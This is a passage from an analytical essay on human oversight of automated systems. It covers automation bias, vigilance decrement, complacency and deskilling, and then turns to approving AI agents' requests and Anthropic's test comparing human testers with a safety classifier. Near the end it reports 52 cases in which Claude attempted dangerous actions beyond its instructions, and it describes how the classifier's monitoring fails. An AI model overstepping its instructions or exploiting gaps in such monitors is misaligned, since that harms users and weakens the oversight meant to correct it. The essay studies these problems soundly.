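Some people follow a system's advice without trusting it much. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers in which many did not think tools that score a defendant's risk were particularly reliable, but preferred to use them because doing so reduced their own professional risk.

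### Wrong advice in medical experiments

Much of the evidence now comes from medicine. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, some of which were wrong. Wrong suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, and the less experienced were more likely to follow them. Mosier found the reverse for pilots' omission errors, so experience does not offer the same protection in every setting.

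A larger American study, led by Sarah Jabbour in 2023, tested 457 clinicians on cases of acute respiratory failure. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, reports that systematically biased AI predictions reduced the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from their unaided level. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to restore their accuracy.

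Training in AI does not remove the problem either. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, in *NEJM AI* (2026), gave 44 physicians in Pakistan a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's answers. Each physician then worked through six written cases and could consult an AI. Half got accurate suggestions in all six cases and scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. The rest got suggestions that contained errors in three of the cases and averaged 73.3%.

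One case described a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that grew worse through the day. Her blood test showed antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves, and cited an electrical test of her muscles that was not in the case. A physician who noticed that the case included no such test had good reason to doubt the rest of the AI's advice.

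The 11.6-point gap is an average over all six cases. If the flawed advice lowered scores only in the three cases that contained it, the gap in those cases was about 23 points. Some of that gap comes from lacking the correct advice that the comparison group received. The trial cannot separate this from the harm done by the flawed advice, because no group worked without AI. All the physicians took the course, so the trial also cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

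The pathology experiment gives a much smaller figure. The specialists made 560 estimates with the program's help. In 38 of them, or about 7%, a specialist who had been on the right side of the 25% line switched to the wrong side, in agreement with the program. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it raised the average error of the resulting estimates from 19 to 28 percentage points.

The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the program was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among estimates where the program was wrong must be higher. But the program may not have caused all of these errors. Nobody repeated the task without it, and estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal, so some specialists would probably have gone from a right estimate to a wrong one on a second look anyway.

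Another 29 estimates moved from the wrong side to the right one. So of the 67 times that specialists changed sides to agree with the program, only 43% were improvements. The program made decisions near the line worse more often than it made them better, but it reduced the average error across all estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and that this evidence does not establish how large or lasting the effect is. That conclusion seems fair. The experiments consistently show that wrong advice misleads professionals, but they measure different things, so their figures cannot be combined into one general rate.

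### Professionals who resist advice

Many professionals do not readily follow a system's advice, and some should follow it more. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed experiments on AI systems that explain their recommendations and asked why only some found automation bias. Five of the studies that found it had recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. These workers had no stake or expertise in the tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend, and had an incentive to finish quickly.

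Two more studies used people with relevant knowledge but gave them tasks they would not do at work. Three others had experts do realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias also had experts do realistic tasks. (The review lists ten studies that found bias but gives the total as nine.) The pattern across the studies suggests that some of what researchers have called automation bias is just lack of interest. But the review compares few studies, which differ in many other ways, and the mammogram and pathology experiments show that specialists can be biased even when doing familiar work.

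The same pattern appears in individual professions. Küper and colleagues (2025) found that dermatologists relied little on AI advice. Clinicians override most drug alerts from their software, though many of those overrides may be correct.

Evidence from real decisions is rarer. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied child-welfare staff who used a computer-generated risk score to screen reports of possible abuse. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, evidently because they used information that the score did not reflect.

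Rejecting good advice also leads to errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 92%, so physicians would have done far better by copying its answers.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists also made poor use of AI predictions. The predictions did not improve their performance on average, while extra information about the patient's circumstances did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as if they were independent of what they had seen for themselves. If a radiologist's judgment and a program's prediction are both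 based on the same shadow on a scan, treating them as separate evidence partly counts the shadow twice. A person can thus undervalue a system overall and still be too reassured when its prediction matches their own judgment.

Agreement from a language model can be even weaker evidence that a person is right. Bihorac describes a trial with 70 American physicians in which some gave the AI their own list of three diagnoses before it answered. In 48% of the 58 such exchanges that the researchers examined, the AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses. When the AI answered first, the two lists overlapped completely in only 3% of cases.

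Whether people accept a wrong output can also depend on the direction of the mistake. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, labelled as coming from a colleague for some teachers and from an algorithm for others. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the suggested mark was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved 2, so it was too lenient.

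When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if it came from an algorithm. Their final marks were on average 1.59 points away from the fair mark, compared with 1.39 when the same mark came from a colleague. After adjusting for differences among the teachers, the researchers estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

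So these teachers neither deferred to AI in general nor distrusted it in general. The label's effect was also small compared with the errors that remained under both labels. The suggested mark was three points off, and even when it was attributed to a colleague, teachers' marks were still off by an average of 1.4 points in the harsh case and 1.9 in the lenient one. Since the checklist made the fair mark easy to work out, much of this remaining error may come from anchoring on the suggested 5, regardless of who proposed it.

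Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh algorithm as competent. This explanation is less secure, because teachers rated the human marker as more able in both situations and gave these ratings after choosing their own mark.

### When following advice still pays

A system that sometimes misleads people can still leave them better off. Suppose correct advice raises a person's accuracy by *g* percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by *l*. If a share *p* of the advice is correct, the average change is *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*. This is positive when

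*p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

The right-hand side is the break-even share of correct advice. If wrong advice did as much damage as correct advice did good, at least half the advice would have to be right. If it did a quarter as much damage, 20% would be enough.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays, to look for injuries and other abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand, before and after seeing an AI's output. They chose a system that had done well on its test images but poorly on X-rays from a hospital. It was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations (57%).

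| Group | Gain when the AI was right (*g*) | Loss when the AI was wrong (*l*) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 13.4 points | 4.8 points | 26% |
| Students | 13.0 points | 9.6 points | 42% |
| Qualified radiographers | 14.7 points | 4.3 points | 23% |

Even this poor system's share of correct advice was above every break-even share, so its advice helped on average. Students needed the advice to be right more often than qualified staff did, because wrong advice harmed their performance more than twice as much. Students also changed their minds in 33% of cases after seeing the AI's diagnosis, compared with 19% for the qualified radiographers.

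An organisation can use the formula to decide whether to offer the advice, but that doesn't mean people should accept all of it. Qualified radiographers scored 57.4% on their own, almost the same as the AI, so copying it every time would have gained them nothing. With its help they reached 64.9%, so they gained by choosing when to follow it. Students improved from 49.9% to 54.3%, but would have done slightly better by copying the AI every time. These figures are rough because the groups were small and there were only 21 examinations, but they show that a reviewer's judgement can make the result more or less accurate than the system's advice alone.

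Counting all mistakes equally may also be wrong. If a mistake caused by wrong advice does *k* times as much harm as one that correct advice prevents, the break-even share becomes *kl* / (*g* + *kl*). With *k* at 3, it rises to 52% for all participants, just below the AI's 57%. For students it rises to 69%, so the advice would do more harm than good. Students became more accurate on average, but they did worse on the cases where mistakes may be more harmful. Their accuracy rose 10.1 points on normal X-rays and fell 3.4 points on those that showed something wrong.

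*g* and *l* are not fixed properties of a system either. Participants in this study often received wrong advice, and their trust in the AI fell during the study. If a more accurate system led people to check less, each wrong output would do more damage and the break-even share would rise. For example, if *l* rose to 30 and *g* stayed at 13.4, 69% of the advice would have to be correct to break even.

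In well-defined tasks, the gains from a good system can easily outweigh the errors people make by accepting its wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports on a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women, in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, AI detection increased the share found to have adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Some of the doctors in these trials probably accepted wrong outputs, but the gains outweighed those errors on the measures the trials used.

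### From planted errors to everyday work

Researchers plant errors in a system's advice so that they can present the same case with right and wrong advice and attribute any difference in people's answers to the advice. This is hard to do in ordinary work, because a system may fail on unusual cases that people would also get wrong without it.

But researchers who plant errors also decide how easy they are to catch. A physician has plenty of evidence against a wrong diagnosis if the patient has drooping eyelids and a positive antibody test, but may have none if she is reading an ambiguous scan. Using a system that makes its own mistakes avoids this problem, but the one that Rainey and colleagues used happened to fail on X-rays that people found relatively easy. Participants working alone got 62% of those right, compared with 49% of the X-rays that the AI got right. They would have been less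 able to catch the errors of a system that failed on the hardest X-rays.

Planted errors are also far more frequent than an organisation would tolerate in a working system. In Qazi's trial, half the cases were flawed for one group, as were 11 of the 21 recommendations in the study by Choudhury and colleagues. If their rates held in the earlier example of 1,000 actions with 20 errors, a reviewer would catch 50% of the wrong actions and stop 16% of the correct ones, preventing 10 errors and holding up about 160 correct actions. She would soon learn that her objections were usually mistaken, and would probably object less. That would lower *f*, but it might also lower *d*, and then more wrong outputs would get through than the experiment suggests.

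The lack of real consequences may have the opposite effect. No patient suffers if someone answering an online survey accepts a wrong diagnosis, and 43% of the participants in the radiography study viewed the X-rays on a mobile phone. A doctor with a real patient has better equipment and more reason to check. None of these experiments measures how far the two distortions cancel out. The child-welfare study avoids both, because the staff were screening real reports and nobody had planted the wrong scores, but it covers only one tool.

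## Missing problems the system does not report

Unlike wrong advice, a problem the system doesn't report gives the reviewer nothing to question. If a fraud filter passes a forged invoice, the reviewer sees an ordinary payment and has to find the forgery herself among thousands of legitimate ones. Skitka's experiments showed that having an automated aid accounts for some of these omission errors, but people also miss rare events without one, so part of the problem comes from the monitoring task itself.

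### Watching for rare events

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a laboratory version of the job, in which a pointer moved round a blank clock face in equal steps and watchers had to report its occasional double jumps. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) describe in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* how detection fell steeply in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement.

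Trying harder does not seem to prevent the decline in attention. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* reports that even highly motivated people found it difficult to stay attentive for that long. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that in Mackworth's experiments, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. An organisation that relies on telling its staff to stay alert is therefore using a measure that did not work in those experiments.

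Rarity also makes people miss things, even when they have just started searching and can look for as long as they like. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

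The gap can be even wider for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may explain some of the difference.

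### Sensitivity and the criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, distinguishes two reasons for missing a fault. One is poor sensitivity, which means the watcher has trouble telling faults from normal operation. The other is a strict criterion, which means she needs a lot of evidence before she acts. She may notice something odd and let it pass because odd things usually turn out to be harmless.

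Suppose the bank's analyst gives every payment a suspicion score in her head. Genuine payments score 0 on average and fraudulent ones score 3, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The gap between the averages is her sensitivity, *s*. Her criterion, *c*, is the score above which she stops a payment. If a missed fraud and a false alarm are equally bad, she makes the fewest mistakes when

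*c* = *s*/2 + ln((1 − *q*)/*q*)/*s*

where *q* is the share of payments that are fraudulent and ln is the natural logarithm. If half of the payments are fraudulent, the best criterion is 1.5. If 1% are, it is 3.03. The table shows what happens to 10,000 payments.

| Fraudulent payments | Criterion | Frauds missed | False alarms | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.5 | 334 (7%) | 334 | 668 |
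| 100 | 1.5 | 7 (7%) | 661 | 668 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 31 (31%) | 61 | 92 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 51 (51%) | 12 | 63 |

When fraud is rare, raising the criterion for flagging a payment from 1.5 to 3.03 cuts the analyst's total mistakes by about 90%, but she misses 51 frauds out of 100 instead of 7. She can still tell fraud from genuine payments just as well as before. A criterion of 2.5 gives a miss rate close to that of Wolfe's volunteers, so people may raise their criterion less than they would if they were only trying to minimise errors.

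A high criterion can be sensible, but only if a miss and a false alarm do equal harm. If missing a fraud does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best criterion for the rare case goes back down to 1.5. An analyst learns how rare fraud is from her daily work, because nearly every payment she looks at is genuine, but she learns much less about the harm from a miss, which may come to light months later in another department.

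Experiments largely support this explanation. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly.

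The true shift may be smaller than 1.8. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals favour striking results. The researchers also could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons. The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Many reviewers in real workplaces get no such feedback, so Caruso and colleagues think laboratory studies may overstate the effect there.

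Some experiments do not fit the explanation that people miss rare targets because they use a stricter criterion for reporting them. A stricter criterion should also reduce false alarms, but in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people missed more targets when they were rare without making fewer false alarms. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when targets were rare, possibly because the task was easy.

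#### Radiologists at work

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect by adding 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital over nine months. The extra cases raised the share of scans showing cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, too little for the radiologists to notice. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 scans in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing that they were in a study, and missed 12% of the cancers.

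Many of the missed cancers were visible enough to find. Radiologists missed 15 in the clinic, but in the laboratory all six readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

The two settings differed in more than rarity, because one was a clinic and the other a laboratory. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, and that this should have reduced misses there. But a clinic also has interruptions and other work.

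Radiologists wrongly flagged 27% of the healthy scans in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. If misses had risen from 12% to 30% only because radiologists were more reluctant to report cancer in the clinic, signal detection theory predicts that false alarms would have fallen to about 10%. The radiologists therefore seem to have also been somewhat worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue in the clinic. But with only 50 healthy scans, chance could explain the difference between 10% and 20%.

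#### What declines during a long watch

Researchers have argued for sixty years over whether the vigilance decrement, the decline in signals reported over a watch, partly reflects a growing reluctance to report them. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that watchers did become more reluctant to report a signal as time passed. The same year, Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that watchers became less able to detect signals. Raja Parasuraman later proposed that this ability fell only when events came quickly and the watcher had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that it declined in most of them, across many kinds of task.

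Part of this apparent loss may come from how researchers calculate sensitivity. In an easy task, people make almost no false alarms, even at the start. If they become stricter about what they report, they report fewer real targets, but their false alarm rate can hardly fall, so the calculation wrongly shows a loss of sensitivity.

David Thomson and colleagues showed this in an experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe. People watched a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. Some people also saw names of other animals, which were more tempting to report by mistake. When the researchers analyzed only the responses to the four-legged animals and these tempting words, they found that the criterion had risen over time but sensitivity had not fallen.

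People monitoring a system may also stop paying attention for a while. During such a lapse, an analyst will miss a crude forgery as easily as a subtle one, whatever her criterion. Two recent studies cited by Hemmerich and colleagues found evidence for these lapses and for a stricter criterion, but not for lower sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate still think it is wrong to rule out a loss of sensitivity for all kinds of task. Many studies cannot settle the question because they record only the detection rate, a practice *Beyond detection rate* criticises because it hides changes in the criterion.

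### Complacency and competing tasks

Mackworth's watchers had only the clock to look at, but most reviewers have other work, and a system that handles one part of the job frees them to attend to the rest. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied this situation in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. In two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants had to notice themselves.

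The researchers varied the share of malfunctions that the routine caught. This share stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of the routine's failures than those with changing reliability. When participants only had to monitor the system, they detected its failures very efficiently, whatever its reliability.

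That last result makes boredom or tiredness an unlikely cause, since people with less to do should have been more bored. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey drew on it in their 2010 review, which explains complacency as a shift of attention from the task a machine is handling to tasks only a person can do. In one air traffic study, for example, the automation failed to flag a conflict between aircraft, and the controllers who missed it had looked at the radar display less often than those who caught it.

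Looking in the right direction may not be enough either. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman later moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, and people still monitored them poorly. A bank analyst could likewise look straight at her filter's status in the middle of her screen without taking in what it showed.

### When checking less is reasonable

Around 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the complacency experiments, arguing that a missed fault does not prove complacency. Anyone with several tasks has to neglect something, and it makes sense to neglect whatever is least likely to go wrong. Even a person who divides her attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault occurs.

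A simple model shows how often she should check. Suppose the bank's filter occasionally stops screening one type of payment without reporting it, and the failure lasts until an analyst checks. Each check costs *m*, such failures start at a rate of *u* per hour, and each undetected hour costs *h*. If she checks every *T* hours, a failure lasts *T*/2 hours on average, so the total cost per hour is *m*/*T* + *uhT*/2. This is lowest when

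*T* = √(2*m*/(*uh*))

If a check costs £5, the filter fails once in 1,000 hours and each undetected hour costs £1,000, she should check about every 3 hours. If a better filter fails once in 100,000 hours, she should check about every 32 hours. So when the filter becomes 100 times more reliable, she can reasonably check a tenth as often. If she checked a hundredth as often, the combined cost of checks and undetected failures would be about five times higher than necessary. She would be complacent, even though the improvement gave her good reason to check less.

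The 1993 experiment does not fit the rational explanation neatly. Some participants in the constant-reliability condition had automation that was always poor, so they had good reason to check it often. Yet detection was worse overall under constant reliability than when reliability alternated. A rational checker should check more when the system fails more often, but these participants seem to have responded to changes in its behaviour instead.

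Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) measured checking directly by recording which readings volunteers opened before accepting a diagnosis from an automated aid. The volunteers were running a simulated life-support system, and the aid diagnosed its faults. They tended to open fewer readings than they needed to verify the diagnosis. But full verification every time is a strict standard, and someone with a reliable aid and other urgent work could reasonably check less.

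Changes in how much a person checks would be more telling. If she checks more when the stakes rise or after she learns of a failure, she is probably weighing the effort of checking against the risk of missing a problem, whereas if she checks little regardless, she is probably complacent. She also cannot know *u* without checking, a difficulty the formula does not show. She takes a quiet month as a sign that the filter is working, but if she has not checked, she knows only that nobody has complained.

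### Taking over after a long wait

A person who notices a fault may also have to take control at once, after hours in which she did not have to intervene. To do this she needs situation awareness, an up-to-date understanding of what is happening and what it means, but she will have built up little of it while someone or something else did the work. Human-factors researchers call the resulting poor performance the out-of-the-loop problem. It affects analysts who take over half-finished cases, and it affected the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 test crash.

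Bainbridge explained in 1983 why better automation can make this worse. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to monitor the machine and step in when it fails. Stepping in takes skill, which people keep through practice, and better automation gives them less of it. When the operator does take control, something has usually gone wrong, so the job is harder than the routine work she no longer practises. She therefore needs more training than an operator who runs the plant by hand.

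Bainbridge also noticed that operators of the first automated plants could draw on what they had learned by running the process manually, experience that people hired later would never have had.

Air France Flight 447 illustrates both difficulties. Over the Atlantic at night in June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the crew suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They stalled the aircraft and did not recover. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the co-pilots had received no training in manual flying at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The faulty readings and confusing warnings also contributed, so the accident does not show how much skill the crew had lost, or whether they had ever had it.

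### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues tested more directly whether professionals lose skill. Four centres in Polish hospitals began using AI to highlight possible polyps at the end of 2021. After that, doctors worked with the AI on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

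Before they began using the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience cannot explain the result.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. The study did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI or go without it for three months, and it had no group of doctors who never used it. The patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Critics also pointed to workload, since busier doctors may search less carefully. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in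 the second, counting those with AI.

The colonoscopies done with AI are another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those 734 patients, a higher rate than without AI in the same months but lower than before the AI was introduced. If loss of skill were the only cause of that drop, it would have to outweigh the AI's help. A change in patients or workload would lower detection rates both with and without AI, even if doctors had lost no skill.

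Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose an ability. They may have got used to the AI pointing out polyps and searched less actively on the days without it. That habit might reverse quickly, whereas a lost skill would take time to rebuild, but patients would be equally badly off in the meantime.

The study exposes a weakness in the randomised trials that favour AI. Those trials compare colonoscopies done with and without AI, sometimes by the same doctors. If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, the unaided group's results will fall and AI will seem more helpful than it is. To measure this loss of skill, researchers would have to assign some doctors to work without AI throughout and test everyone unaided at the start and the end.

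### Whether overseeing AI agents wears people down

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and go further, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no new experiments.

According to the paper, a developer who uses a coding agent has to do her own job and oversee the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, tool calls and code faster than she can read them, so she takes shortcuts. In one study the paper cites, experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers who rely on tests in this way make an omission error when they miss a mistake that the tests do not cover.

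The developer also gets less practice because the agent does the work. Over time she becomes less able to judge the agent's code, and a newcomer may never learn to. Companies may also use her approvals to train later versions of the agent. If she approves confident, easily skimmed summaries without checking them, training could favour agents that produce such summaries, which would make careful checking even less likely.

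The first part of this argument has the strongest support. Decades of research show that people monitor poorly when they have other tasks, and the developers' shortcuts are what we would expect from that research. The claim of lasting damage has weaker support, because much of the evidence comes from people who used AI to do a task, not from people who oversaw it. One study, for instance, found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it did not test whether they became worse at spotting a model's mistakes.

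Using an agent and overseeing one can affect skill differently. A developer who stops writing code loses practice, as Bainbridge predicted, but a reviewer who spends her day looking for errors in an agent's code practises at least part of what oversight requires and might get better at it. The slogan fits the developer better than the reviewer, although Mitchell and colleagues focus on people who must do both jobs.

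The training loop is a hypothesis, and the paper presents it as one. It would arise only if companies treated approvals as a sign of success without independently checking whether the work was correct. A company that did check could notice that approvals were rising while quality was not.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often as part of a long plan already under way, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. The research on rare targets suggests a further difficulty, because people adapt by finding out when they were wrong, and a reviewer who misses an unreported fault may never find out.

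To settle the question, researchers would need to follow the same reviewers for months, plant occasional faults in the agents' work and record how many the reviewers catch. Some reviewers would need to keep doing part of the work by hand. If only the reviewers who stopped doing so got worse, loss of practice would be the cause. If both groups declined equally, the cause would more likely be overseeing itself or the growing difficulty of the agents' work.

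## Approving many requests in a row

Someone who oversees an AI agent may have to answer hundreds of requests a day, nearly all harmless. If the agent needs her approval before it acts, leaving a request unanswered should be safe, but it holds up her own work. Approving takes one keystroke, while refusing requires her to work out what the command would do and tell the agent what to do instead. After enough harmless requests, she may start approving them without reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue.

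The arrangement then works like a veto, because a dangerous action goes ahead unless she makes an effort to stop it. Suppose she answers every request but reads only a share *a* of them and approves the rest unread. The earlier formulas for veto apply, with *a* in place of *r*, the chance of a timely response. In the example of 1,000 actions with 20 errors, a reviewer who reads 20% of requests lets 17.6 errors through, the same number as under veto with a 20% response rate. If she had answered only the requests she read and left the others waiting, 1.6 errors would have got through.

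As with the bank's filter, checking less can be reasonable. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, each request takes ten seconds to read, and a careful reader catches 60% of the dangerous ones, she spends about 46 hours reading for every dangerous request she stops. That time is worth spending to save a customer database, but not to avoid five minutes of repairs.

Users often can't tell from a request how much harm it could do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, for example, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Reports of damage don't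 show how often users prevented it by refusing a request, so they can't be used to measure how well approval works overall.

Many people who use Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, no longer approve commands one at a time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had a rule that allowed any shell command by June 2026. Another 43% had rules that let the agent run programs such as Python, which in practice allows nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

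These settings may reflect tiredness as much as trust. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they decide on an agent's requests. How closely people checked depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. The researchers advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. If a tool uses past approvals to decide when to stop asking, a tired user's clicks would lead it to ask less.

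### Anthropic's test of human approval

In August 2026 Anthropic announced it was replacing most permission prompts in Claude Code with an automated check called auto mode, and published a test of how well people had been reviewing those prompts. It had hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

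Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a language model that decides whether the agent's riskier actions may go ahead. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no check. For other actions, a fast filter that leans towards blocking gives a yes or no, and a slower step then reasons about whatever the filter flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide, and if the agent has no way to ask anyone, the session ends.

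The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
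| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone.

Testers added little partly because their catches overlapped with the classifier's. They refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so the commands it missed also seem to have been harder for people to catch. But testers added little mainly because they caught few commands overall. Even if they had caught 13.6% of both groups, the combined figure would have been only 90.5%. A reviewer who caught 60% of the classifier's misses would have brought the total to about 96%.

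Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, though testers who click quickly may also be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. But fatigue within the session cannot explain most of the misses. If testers had refused 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, and still approved more than 870. Many may have already had a habit of approving, or never had much reason to read the prompts, like other reviewers who rarely see a real problem.

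Anthropic sells Claude Code and has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. It reports that auto mode users at companies that adopted the feature produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. The testers had no code of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than developers working on their own projects. But people who know they are in an evaluation often take more care than usual. The low catch rate gets some support from an experiment by Yan, described by Salerno and colleagues, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions and explicitly approved most of those that went beyond its task.

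Anthropic's comparison also leaves out how often the testers refused harmless commands. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

That evaluation also included 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous beyond its instructions. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR" without meaning that it could overwrite the shared history of the code. Any classifier has to infer what the user meant, which the user already knows. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from actions that employees had refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so people had caught at least some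 of them.

The six commands that only testers caught are therefore a poor measure of what human review can add. Someone chose the planted commands because they were plainly dangerous, and the classifier has more than twenty rules against familiar dangers, such as mass deletion and sending data outside the company. A harm that nobody foresaw may match none of those rules. A developer who reads the prompt and knows that a dull-looking folder holds the only copy of a customer's records might stop its deletion. Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

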